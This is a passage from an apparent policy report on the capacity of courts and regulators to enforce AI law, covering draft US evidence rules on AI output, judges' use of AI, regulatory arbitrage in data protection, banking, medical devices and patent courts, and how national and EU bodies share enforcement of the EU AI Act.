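Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert. Suppose the rejected woman sues the employer, and a personnel manager who doesn't know how the software works produces a printout scoring her at 41 out of 100 as proof that she was a weak candidate. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts the federal evidence rules, has proposed a new Rule 707 that would apply Rule 702's requirements to the printout. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026).

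In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Judge Furman (2026), describes the comments as mixed. A few commentators saw no problem to solve yet. Testimony in U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) quotes a commentary that considered parties unlikely ever to offer such evidence without an expert, because doing so would be so risky. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already doing so, especially in criminal cases.

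In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule and then held it back. Under the new draft, anyone offering AI output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though in exceptional cases other proof, such as convincing validation tests, might be enough. A draft note sets out what judges should check:

- whether the training data represent the people in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions;
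- whether someone else can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined the system.

A judge should usually exclude an AI system's result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless an expert can show from validation studies that the system rarely errs.

A judge reviewing a regulator's own tests could use the same list, but the rule is only a draft and binds nobody. It would exclude the employer's printout, but it would also exclude evidence from poorly staffed enforcers, such as results from a bias-testing tool that a state attorney general's office had bought but nobody there could explain. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's parent body sent the rule back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule could not take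 effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project on AI evidence.

That project includes a draft rule on deepfakes, which are convincing AI fabrications. A party who calls a recording fake would first have to produce evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not genuine. So far the problem looks rare. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 15 of the 931 judges who replied to a January 2026 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, had seen a litigant challenge evidence as a deepfake. The survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. Brinsa also describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated audiovisual material led to an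 indictment. The committee learned of the case from one judge's survey answer. Nobody has established that AI produced the material.

Disputes over whether evidence is fake could easily arise in AI enforcement. If a complainant has only screenshots of what a chatbot told her, the company can call them fabricated, and the records that would prove otherwise are on the company's servers.

### Who decides what an AI law means

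American judges also have to interpret more of the law themselves than they used to. From 1984, under the *Chevron* ruling, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even when the judge would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright*, and judges now have to find the best reading themselves.

Suppose Congress regulated software that "substantially assists" a hiring decision, and an agency took this to include any ranking that recruiters usually follow. Before 2024, a judge would have asked only whether that reading was reasonable. Now she must decide whether it is the best reading, which requires some understanding of how recruiters respond to software rankings.

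After *Loper Bright*, courts still defer considerably to agencies on questions of fact, such as whether the software marks down career breaks. Congress can also expressly let an agency define a term, and a judge may still adopt an agency's reading because its reasoning is thorough and persuasive. An agency with engineers can support its reading with data on what recruiters did, so the decision probably makes technical capacity more valuable to agencies. The decision doesn't govern state courts, which follow their own states' rules when they review state agencies.

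Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, thought judges lacked the knowledge for such questions, and at the hearing she had used a future AI law as an example. An air pollution ruling the Court had issued the day before the decision helped her argument. It confused nitrogen oxides, which form smog, with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, and the Court had to correct it. The majority answered that interpreting statutes is a judge's job even when the subject is technical, and that agencies can still explain the technology in court. Agencies had also changed their readings from one administration to the next, which makes it harder to believe that expertise was behind them.

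### Whether specialist judges do better

Congress tested specialisation in the Patent Pilot Program, which began in 2011 and ran for ten years in selected federal districts. Courts there still assigned patent cases at random, but judges outside the programme could pass cases to judges in it. Its sponsors hoped that judges who saw more patent cases would make fewer mistakes. According to Davis, writing on the website of the law firm Sterne Kessler, the Federal Judicial Center reported mixed results in 2016 and 2019. Cases before the programme's judges moved somewhat faster, but the appeals court upheld patent decisions at an "overwhelming" rate whether or not the judge had taken part.

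This is weak evidence against specialisation. When an appeals court upholds nearly everything, specialists have little room to do better. If it reversed 10% of ordinary judges' decisions and 8% of specialists', a study would need about 3,200 appealed decisions from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Ordinary judges may also have passed their hardest cases to specialists, which would hide any gain in skill. Appeals are also an imperfect measure, because a decision that is upheld can still be wrong.

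Judges also need a steady supply of cases to specialise. A busy patent judge may see dozens in a year, while New York's AI hiring law led to two complaints in two years. For now, a specialist AI judge would have very few cases to learn from.

### How judges use AI themselves

Training could reach more judges than specialisation, but the best recent figures show that most federal judges have had no AI training from their courts. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) e-mailed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 answered. Of these, 38% had never used an AI tool in their work, and only 22% used one at least weekly. Only 39% recalled their court administration offering training on AI, and three-quarters of those attended, or about 29% of all the judges who answered.

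| | Bankruptcy judges | Magistrate judges | District judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended AI training | 37% | 40% | 17% |
| Let staff use AI | 30% | 40% | 33% |
| Formally prohibit it | 7% | 27% | 26% |
| Have no official policy | 33% | 23% | 14% |

District judges, who conduct most federal trials, had the least training of the three groups. But each group included only a few dozen people, and even for the whole sample the margin of error was about nine points either way. Judges who are interested in AI may also have been more likely to reply. The training covered how to use AI, which would help only a little with judging someone else's test of it. The answers are better evidence of how differently judges run their offices. One judge banned AI for case research and decisions after a test of a legal research tool. Another described a law clerk's experiment in which ten of the eleven cases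 that an AI tool cited were fake.

In 2025, errors of this kind reached published rulings. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey and Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew decisions containing invented material. An intern working for Neals had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and one of Wingate's clerks had used Perplexity, another AI tool. According to TribLive, both judges said the drafts had skipped their normal review.

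Neals then banned AI for research and drafting in his chambers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). A few months later, Anthony Porcelli, a Florida magistrate judge, told a conference that he had used an AI tool to research a question during a hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). The federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, plans no standing orders on AI and will handle problems case by case, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Canada instead gives its federal judges common guidance on AI tools and deepfakes, which its judicial council updated in October 2026, according to Mach's *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (2026).

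### Whether the parties' experts are enough

Litigants found the mistakes that Judges Neals and Wingate had missed, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. This supports an old argument that judges need little technical skill because each side has good reason to attack the other's evidence. If the authority's paired CVs are flawed, the maker's statistician will tell the court, and the judge only has to decide which explanation is sound.

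The argument depends on both sides being able to pay. If a proper test and an expert to defend it cost $100,000 and a rejected applicant's claim is worth $30,000, no expert will appear on her side. American class actions partly solve this by combining thousands of small claims, and the plaintiffs suing Workday can probably afford good statisticians. Outside such cases, the technical evidence may go unchecked. In the decade before the pandemic, for instance, most debt suits in the American courts for which data are available ended in a ruling for the collector because the defendant never responded.

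Judges need technical skill even when both sides pay for experts, because under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 the judge decides whether an expert may testify. If a confused judge excludes both experts, the regulator suffers more than the company because it usually has to prove its case.

A judge's technical knowledge can make up for some of the difference in money between the parties. A judge who knows to ask for error rates by group, or for the April version of the software, can obtain evidence from the company that a poorer opponent did not think to request. But judges can do this only in cases that somebody brings, so better training would not help the applicant with the $30,000 claim. Training would help most when a small authority with one statistician faces a company that has hired five.

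## Regulatory arbitrage: when companies choose the weaker enforcer

A company that wants to avoid skilled regulators and strict courts can sometimes arrange to answer to different ones. In 2010 the law professor Victor Fleischer defined regulatory arbitrage as structuring a deal to exploit "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, retells Fleischer's example of a company that would govern itself best under Delaware law but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, changing its legal home but not its business. Fleischer considers this rational as long as the savings exceed the extra cost of the arrangement.

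### A softer law or a weaker enforcer

Like the Bermuda company, Facebook chose a softer law. In 2018 it changed its terms to move responsibility for the data of 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish office to its American headquarters, which faced less strict privacy law.

A company can also stay under the same law and choose who enforces it. *Supervisory arbitrage and real effects* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2025), a study of international banks, separates regulation (the rules) from supervision (checking that banks follow them). Banks can seek out a weaker version of either. Governments usually respond to arbitrage by making their laws more alike, which removes the reason to look for a softer law but not the reason to look for a weaker enforcer.

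Companies have several routes to a more convenient enforcer:

- They can establish the business in a country whose authority is weak.
- Where one authority leads for a whole region, they can put the office that takes the relevant decisions in its territory and leave most of their staff and customers elsewhere.
- Where an outside body certifies products before sale, they can pick the certifier.
- In a lawsuit, the side that sues can often pick the court.
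- They can change their corporate structure, for example by moving an activity into a subsidiary that answers to another regulator.
- They can withhold a product from a strict market and sell it everywhere else.

### When moving pays

In the earlier deterrence example, complying with a rule cost a company €1 million and the fine for a breach was €10 million. Suppose the company is based in country A and sells in both A and country B. A breach leads to a fine 20% of the time if the company is based in A and 5% of the time if it is based in B. Moving to B costs €0.3 million.

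| | Expected fine | Compliance | Moving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A and comply | 0 | €1.0m | 0 | €1.0m |
| Stay in A and break the rule | €2.0m | 0 | 0 | €2.0m |
| Move to B and break the rule; only B can act | €0.5m | 0 | €0.3m | €0.8m |
| Move to B and break the rule; A can still act on sales in A | at least €2.0m | 0 | €0.3m | at least €2.3m |

If enforcement falls to the authority where the company is established, the company gains €0.2 million by moving to B and breaking the rule. Customers in A lose the protection of their own authority, which is just as capable as before but no longer has the case. If each authority can act on sales in its own territory, the company would waste the €0.3 million by moving, and it will comply wherever it is based. The gap between the two authorities is the same in both cases, so the rule on jurisdiction determines whether a company can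 exploit it.

Moving no longer saves the company money once Country B's chance of imposing a fine rises above 7%, so B can remove the incentive to move without matching A. The company would also stay where it was if moving cost more than €0.5 million.

If every authority could act on its own territory, the company could sell a compliant version in A and a careless one in B, leaving people in B no better protected than before. A firm that sells in 27 countries might also have to defend the same product before 27 authorities. Lawmakers therefore have good reasons to choose a single authority, but everybody then depends on it.

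### Europe's data protection authorities

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes close to the first rule. Since May 2018, a company that handles personal data in several countries has usually answered to a lead authority in the country where it has its main establishment. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the disagreement persists, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national authorities, settles it with a binding decision.

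The largest cases have gone to very few countries. *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (Ryan and Toner, 2021), a report for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, lists Apple, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and TikTok among the companies under Ireland's Data Protection Commission, and Amazon and PayPal under Luxembourg's authority. In May 2021 the Irish authority was the lead in 164 cross-border cases. It had sent other authorities four draft decisions in three years, while Spain's authority had sent 41 on a smaller budget. These counts exaggerate the contrast because they treat a decision about a small Spanish firm as equal to one about Facebook, but four is still very few.

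Technical staff were scarce at almost all of the EU's data protection authorities. Ryan and Toner counted 293 technology specialists, just under 10% of all staff. Only five countries had more than ten specialists, and 15 had four or fewer. The Irish authority hired five companies to provide some of its expertise, under a contract worth over €2 million, according to ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*.

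In 2020 the European Commission said that Ireland and Luxembourg might need larger data protection authorities than their populations would suggest, according to Insurance Journal's *Ireland, Luxembourg Lag in Support for Policing EU Data Privacy Compliance* (2020). The Irish authority's staff grew by 79% between 2020 and 2024, more than any other country's, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). It had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and €29 million in funding that year, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

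The large fines imposed by Ireland and Luxembourg are weak evidence against the idea that big companies found lenient regulators there. By late 2023 Ireland had imposed €2.8 billion and Luxembourg €746 million, together about 84% of all GDPR fines by value. But maximum fines rise with turnover, and these two authorities supervise the companies with the largest turnovers. Much of the Irish total was also imposed because other countries insisted. More than two-fifths of it comes from the largest fine, €1.2 billion against Facebook's owner Meta in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The Irish authority had not proposed any fine in that case, and the European Data Protection Board ordered one.

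The Board had made nine binding decisions by November 2023, including that one, and in all nine it told the lead authority to change its draft. The Board had overruled the Irish authority in 67% of its EU-wide investigations, according to ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023), though that percentage covers only a handful of cases. Lead authorities had issued about 1,500 draft decisions by then, so disputes rarely reached a binding decision, but those that did involved many of the companies that matter most.

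The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), which had long complained about underfunding, concluded in 2023 that money was not the main problem. In 2025 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of data to China, and this time the other authorities agreed without a formal dispute. That was nearly half of the €1.15 billion in fines that MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025* reports for all national authorities that year. By then the Irish authority had both more staff and new commissioners, and either change could have made it tougher.

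French fines against Google show how the rules on jurisdiction affect which regulator can act against the same company. Cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, come under a separate EU directive that has no lead authority. The French authority can therefore act directly on behalf of French users, and it fined Google €100 million in 2020 and €150 million a year later. Under the GDPR, it fined Google €50 million in January 2019, when Google's Irish company did not yet take the relevant decisions. Google put the Irish company in charge that month, and the Irish regulator became its lead authority.

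TikTok established itself in Ireland while the Dutch authority was investigating how it treated children's data. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined it €750,000 for a privacy notice that was only in English and passed the rest of the investigation to the Irish authority. Two years later, the Irish authority fined TikTok €345 million over children's data. The move delayed the outcome but probably did not save TikTok money.

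A GDPR reform adopted in November 2025 deals mainly with delay. Mondaq's *Enhancing GDPR Enforcement* reports that the political agreement gives authorities 12 months for a simple cross-border case and 15 months for a complex one, with one extension of up to 12 months for complex cases. Lead authorities must also share a summary of the main issues early, before they settle on a view. The reform covers cases that begin after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New Era for Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. It keeps the lead-authority rule, and deadlines don't give an authority more engineers, so an overstretched authority might meet them by investigating less. The Irish commissioner Dale Sunderland has called the long-term effects uncertain, according to IAPP's *Ireland's DPC commissioner says long-term effects of cross-border enforcement harmonization uncertain*.

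### Why the companies were in Dublin anyway

None of this proves that technology companies went to Ireland for its regulator. ITPro attributes their presence to favourable taxes, and Ireland also offers an English-speaking workforce inside the EU. The dates support this explanation. Apple has been in Cork since 1980, and Google and Facebook opened offices in Dublin in the 2000s, long before the GDPR. In *Data protection offices need proper resources now more than ever*, an Irish Times columnist recalls warning in February 2012 that the proposed rules would make Ireland's authority the regulator of these multinationals for all of Europe, because the country was already courting them.

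The companies have stayed in Ireland even though its authority has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, which suggests that lenient enforcement was never their main reason for being there.

For a user in Portugal, though, it hardly matters why a company chose Dublin. A company that came for the tax rate still answers to the Irish authority, and if that authority is slow, the user's complaint is handled slowly too. Unequal capacity under a lead-authority rule can weaken enforcement without any company planning it.

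### Banks that lend where supervision is lighter

Bank lending is easier to study than the location of headquarters because banks can shift lending quickly and often. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied bank lending from 26 countries to 120 others and found strong evidence that money moved towards countries with fewer regulations. Banks' foreign claims grew from $1.3 trillion in 1990 to nearly $34 trillion in 2007.

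Money that flows to a lightly regulated country does not always escape its home country's rules. Those rules still apply if a bank lends directly from its head office, but a loan made by a foreign subsidiary is regulated by the subsidiary's host country. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Syndicated Loans* (Demirguc-Kunt, Horvath and Huizinga, 2019) examined which part of a bank made each syndicated loan, in which several banks lend jointly to one company, and found that banks tended to shift loans to countries with less strict regulation and supervision. *The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks' International Lending Flows* (Temesvary, 2015) found that between 2003 and 2013 American banks were more likely to enter countries with laxer capital and disclosure rules.

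Laxer countries may also attract banks for other reasons, such as faster growth. Beck and colleagues have the best answer to this problem. Suppose a Spanish bank has subsidiaries in Chile and Peru, and the Spanish supervisor signs a cooperation agreement with Peru's. Risks become harder to hide in Peru because the two supervisors share information, so Peru becomes less attractive to the bank. Nothing has changed in Chile, so if the Chilean subsidiary now lends more, local demand is unlikely to be the reason.

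They tested this idea on 1,617 loans and found that subsidiaries lent more, and at lower rates, when cooperation elsewhere increased. A one-standard-deviation rise in cooperation raised lending by nearly two standard deviations. The size of that effect is hard to believe, particularly because agreements covered only 7% of the average group's foreign assets outside the subsidiary's country, but its direction is more credible. The result is also evidence about enforcement, because the agreements changed how supervisors worked together without changing the rules.

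The extra loans went mostly to sound companies that the banks already knew, and those companies then invested more and earned higher profits. These benefits give a government a reason to keep its supervision light, which may help explain why differences in supervision between countries last.

Evidence from acquisitions is also mixed. Karolyi and Taboada (2015) studied more than 900 cross-border bank takeovers between 1995 and 2012 and found that buyers tended to face stricter regulation at home than their targets did. Share prices rose more when the buyer's home rules were stricter. They took this as a sign of a fairly benign form of arbitrage, because shareholders seemed to expect better-run banks and not just riskier ones.

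American banks could sometimes change supervisors without leaving the country. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision by changing its licence. The agency was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, and Congress abolished it after the financial crisis. In *Reverse Regulatory Arbitrage*, Henderson and Tung propose having regulators bid for banks instead.

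### Certifiers and the PIP breast implants

Choosing a certifier is even easier than changing a licence. Before selling a breast implant in the EU, a manufacturer needs the approval of a notified body, an organisation that a state authorises to certify products. The manufacturer can choose a body in any member state and pays that body's fee.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical gel. According to the facts before the EU's Court of Justice in a 2017 case, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected the company's business records or ordered a check of the implants themselves. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women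 around the world had PIP implants.

The court decided that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read a company's records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. Yet PIP's purchasing records might have shown that it was not buying enough medical gel for the implants it sold. Checking them would have required bookkeeping skills more than knowledge of chemistry, so the certifier lacked working routines more than technical experts.

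In 2012, journalists at the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph found evidence that companies could shop for a certifier. They posed as the makers of a hip implant modelled on a design with known problems, and staff at several notified bodies signalled that they would approve it. The PIP case, the best-known failure of the system, is weaker evidence of arbitrage. TÜV Rheinland was a large and respected organisation, nobody has shown that PIP chose it for being lax, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before the visits.

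EU legislation passed in 2017 made surprise inspections compulsory and tightened checks on certifiers, known as notified bodies. The stricter standards made it harder for manufacturers to find a lenient certifier, but they also left fewer certifiers to do the work. Manufacturers then complained of long waits, and the EU gave them more time to obtain new certificates.

### The patent court in East Texas

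Filing a lawsuit in one court instead of another costs almost nothing, and American patent owners have made heavy use of that choice. At its peak, the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas received more than 40% of the country's patent cases, although the district has about 1% of the population. One judge there had a quarter of the national total, according to Patent Progress' *Forum Selling and Judge Shopping* (2020).

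Patent law was the same in every district, so patent owners could only have been choosing districts for how judges applied it. Klerman and Reilly argue in *Forum Selling* that a few judges wanted more cases, for prestige or to benefit the local economy, and made their procedures more favourable to plaintiffs, who choose where to sue. A few such judges can affect many cases because their courts attract a disproportionate share of them.

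In 2017 the Supreme Court's *TC Heartland* decision made it harder for patent owners to sue a company outside its home jurisdiction. The Eastern District of Texas's share of patent cases fell to about 10%, according to Finnegan's *East Texas Reclaims Its Patent Crown* (2026). The decision changed which courts could hear a case, but patent law itself did not change and the judges were largely the same. This is about as close as the evidence comes to the two-country example.

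Patent owners then turned to the Western District of Texas, where a quirk in how the court assigned cases let them ensure that theirs went to Judge Alan Albright. He had more than 800 cases in 2021, nearly a quarter of all patent cases in the country, according to *Forum Crowding*, an article in the California Law Review. In July 2022 an order spread the district's new patent cases among a dozen judges, and patent owners went back to the Eastern District, as Bloomberg Government's *Texas Patent Pendulum Swings Back From West to Eastern District* (2024) describes. By August 2026 the Eastern District was once again the country's busiest patent court.

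Companies facing patent suits adjusted too. Patent owners can still sue a company where it infringes the patent and has a regular place of business. In 2019 Apple closed its two stores in the Eastern District of Texas and opened one just outside it. Apple did not say it did this to avoid patent suits, but patent lawyers readily inferred it.

Patent owners in the Texas cases wanted a court that enforced patents vigorously. The cases are evidence that parties choose their enforcer when they can, but whether they choose the weaker one depends on who is choosing. A company facing regulation will usually want less enforcement than a patent owner does.

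### What draws companies to stricter places

If companies looked only for leniency, governments that wanted their business would keep relaxing enforcement, in a race to the bottom. Theorists disagree about whether this happens. Beck and colleagues cite one model in which national bank regulators set their standards too low because they ignore the benefits that higher standards would bring to other countries, and several later models in which regulators who do not coordinate end up in a race to the top.

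Companies also have practical reasons to prefer a more capable regulator. A company planning a product for ten years wants to know what its regulator will accept, and an authority with engineers can tell it. An authority without them may answer late, change its mind after a scandal or, as in the earlier example with mistaken fines, punish companies that did nothing wrong. Houston and colleagues found that bank money flowed much more strongly towards lighter regulation when the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well. Banks apparently wanted lighter rules together with good courts. Similarly, Taylor points out in *What Does Forum Shopping in the Eastern District of Texas Mean* that some courts gained real expertise in patents by attracting so many cases, which is useful to both sides.

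Pollman adds that companies cannot pick laws one at a time. A business that moves for a place's tax system, for example, also gets its workforce, investors and reputation. This is probably why the evidence of arbitrage is strongest for loans and lawsuits, which are easy to redirect, and weakest for headquarters. She also argues that a company known for dodging rules can lose public approval, which makes it costlier to operate.

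Companies can choose to satisfy a stricter regulator to reach a large market. In May 2023 Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in 180 countries but left out the EU. Ireland's Data Protection Commission said that Google had not given it enough information about privacy. Google made changes and launched Bard in the EU that July. European users had to wait two months, but Google evidently thought that complying was better than losing some 450 million people.

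Once a company has adapted its product for a large market with strict rules, it may find it cheaper to sell that version everywhere. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. She thinks it requires more than a large market. Among other things, the market's regulators must have the capacity to enforce its rules.

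## The EU AI Act: one law, 27 national enforcers

Bradford's condition about enforcement capacity is hard for the EU AI Act to meet because an office in Brussels shares enforcement with authorities in 27 countries. Whether the problems seen in data protection and medical certification could recur with AI depends on how the Act divides that work.

### Who enforces what

| Body | Where it sits | Main task |
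|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authorities | One or more in each country | Check AI systems on the market, take complaints, impose fines |
| Notifying authorities | One or more in each country | Approve and monitor the notified bodies that certify some high-risk systems before sale |
| AI Office | European Commission | Enforce the rules on general-purpose models and, since July 2026, on some AI systems |
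| AI Board | One representative per country | Advise and coordinate |
| Scientific panel | Independent experts chosen by the Commission | Advise the AI Office and, on request, national authorities |

The Board cannot decide cases, and Marcelin cites researchers who describe its role as limited to advice and coordination. The scientific panel could matter more to a small authority because it gives access to experts the authority could not hire itself, although the authority may have to pay the same fee as the Commission.

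A country may divide market surveillance among several bodies, but the Act limits its choice in some areas. Regulated products such as medical devices normally stay with the authority that already checks them. The Act requires countries to assign high-risk systems used in policing, border control and the courts to the data protection authority or a body with equivalent independence. These are some of the most sensitive uses of AI. Many data protection authorities had only a handful of technology specialists in 2021, though some have probably hired more since.

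Each country also had to list the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, and all 27 have done so. Listing them was easy because they already existed and being listed brought them no extra staff. But these bodies depend on market surveillance authorities for documents, and by June 2026 six countries had not yet named such an authority.

### A product sold in several countries

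Under the AI Act, each national authority can enforce the rules for most AI systems sold in its territory, wherever the maker is based. The Act has no lead-authority system like the one that gave Ireland so many data protection cases.

Suppose an Irish company sells the CV-scoring software in ten countries, and Finland's authority finds that it marks down applicants for career breaks. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, the Finnish authority tells the company to correct the fault. If the problem reaches beyond Finland, the authority also informs the European Commission and the other countries. If the company does not correct the fault in time, Finland can provisionally ban the software or have it withdrawn from the Finnish market, and it notifies the others of either measure.

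The other authorities then have three months to object, and the Irish authority has no more say than any other. If nobody objects, the Finnish measure counts as justified and every other country has to restrict the software too. If an authority objects, or the Commission thinks the ban breaches EU law, the Commission decides within six months of the notification, according to the European Commission's *Article 81*. Either all the countries then restrict the software or Finland lifts its ban. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, authorities have 30 days to object and the Commission has 60 days to decide.

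A capable authority can therefore protect people in countries whose own authority would never have found the fault. If each of the ten authorities had an independent 5% chance of finding it, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. The real figure is probably lower, because authorities may wait for one another and some faults appear only in one language. For a product sold in only one country, the chance would stay at 5%.

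The procedure spreads bans but not fines. A company that Finland fines will not automatically owe anything in the other nine countries, so deterrence there still depends on the local authority. The procedure can also spread mistakes. An authority that relied on the overall impact ratio might ban sound software, and the other countries would have three months to notice the error, which would require someone there who can check the Finnish test.

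### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus. It entered into force on 27 July and moved a good deal of work to Brussels.

The AI Office already had sole charge of general-purpose models. It now has sole charge of AI systems built on those models when one company or corporate group developed both. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise some systems even when one company developed both the system and its model. These include systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems provided by police, border agencies and financial institutions.

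A company that sells a hiring tool built on its own AI model answers to the AI Office, while a competitor that builds much the same tool on a model rented from someone else answers to the national authorities. In both cases the employer using the tool answers to the national authority, so a rejected applicant's complaint may concern two enforcers.

A national authority that suspects the first company can ask the AI Office to act. The request has to set out the facts, the provisions that the company has allegedly broken and well-founded reasons for suspicion, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will take the case. Writing such a request takes some technical skill. An authority that cannot test the software may have little to send except the complaint itself. (The applicant can also complain to the Office directly.)

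The AI Office received strong powers to go with the new work. It can enter business premises, order a company to give access to its system and explain it, appoint outside experts and make a company's promises legally binding. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. If a company broke the rules, the Office can recover the full cost of the case from it, including the cost of staff, which could ease the Office's budget. Fines go to the general EU budget. The amendments require that the Office receive "adequate resources", but subject to the normal budget procedure, so they don't guarantee any particular number of staff.

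The same law postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. For the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the EU's text include delays in producing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Nobody can say how much of the postponement each caused, but the countries that were late helped to postpone the rules everywhere, even in countries that had been ready on time. Weak capacity in some countries can therefore weaken enforcement in others, an effect that the bank and securities studies would not have picked up.

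The postponement could also exempt some systems indefinitely. A high-risk system first sold before the new date falls under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The CV software in the earlier example might escape the duties if its maker launched it in November 2027 and then left the design alone. Software is usually updated, so much depends on which changes count as significant. To show that a significant change happened, an authority will need version histories and somebody who can read them.

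Other parts of the Act already apply. Bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and since 2 August 2026 chatbots have had to tell people they are talking to a machine. A ban on systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent followed on 2 December 2026. A country without a market surveillance authority therefore has a gap in enforcement now.

### Which countries were ready

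Countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* An overview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, shows that by 17 June 2026 nine countries had named both kinds of authority, 12 had done so in part, and six had named neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Germany has since named both, bringing the total to at least ten.

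The Commission's list of contact points is a less reliable guide. In spring 2026 it still left out Finland, Denmark and Hungary, which had already passed their rules. The Commission notes that it can open a formal infringement procedure against a country that misses the deadline.

Estonia is a leader in e-government, so its place among the six is surprising. Once it chooses a regulator, it may still build that regulator's capacity quickly.

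| | Legal position | Coordinating body | Other market surveillance authorities | Who approves certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Law in force 2 August 2025 | Agency for Digital Government | Data protection authority, court administration | Agency for Digital Government |
| Ireland | Regulations made in 2025 | Enterprise minister, until a National AI Office takes over | 15 existing bodies in all | Four bodies |
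| Finland | Law in force 1 January 2026 | Transport and communications agency | Several, including the energy authority and the medicines agency | Four bodies |
| Germany | Law in force 29 July 2026 | Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) | Sector authorities for regulated products | Federal Network Agency, under the draft law |
| Spain | Law still in draft in June 2026 | AI supervisory agency, founded in 2023 | Sector authorities | A government directorate for AI (proposed) |

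Most of the table comes from the Future of Life Institute. The German date comes from a Swedish news page, Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). That date is four days short of a year after the deadline.

Spain had a specialised agency two years before the deadline but no finished law to go with it. For most of a year, Germany had a large, experienced regulator of telecoms and energy networks that lacked a legal mandate for AI. Neither delay proves much about technical skill. Hungary was on time, but its market surveillance authority is a government minister, which raises doubts because the Act requires these authorities to work independently and without bias.

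Denmark is the hardest case to classify. The Future of Life Institute counts it as complete because its law names three authorities, but B.T. reported a year after that law took effect that the country had no national supervisor. The accounts could both be right if the law does not cover the transparency duties that had just begun. If B.T. is right, a Dane with a complaint about a chatbot has no national supervisor to take it to.

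The countries also differ in how many bodies share the work. Cyprus has given every task to its communications commissioner. Ireland has 15 market surveillance bodies, the Dutch government has proposed ten, and a Latvian government report suggested 12 to 14. Dividing the work lets a medicines agency apply what it knows about patients and clinical evidence, but it also leaves fewer engineers at each body.

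Comparable staffing figures are still scarce. The Future of Life Institute's overview of all 27 countries lists the responsible authorities but not their staff numbers. A German draft law includes 100 full-time posts. With the same number of posts relative to its population, Ireland would have six or seven for its 15 authorities. Yet those authorities would face much the same range of products, because companies that sell software across the EU sell it in both countries. Ireland's planned National AI Office, which was due by August 2026, is meant partly to coordinate the 15 authorities.

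### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Some accounts put the AI Office's model evaluation unit at about 40 staff when the Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026, probably rounding up the 36 that Stan reported. Ofcom, by comparison, has 60 AI specialists. If evaluating a leading model properly took six people three months, a unit of 36 could evaluate 24 models a year if its staff did nothing else. They also have to read documents, question companies and follow up incidents.

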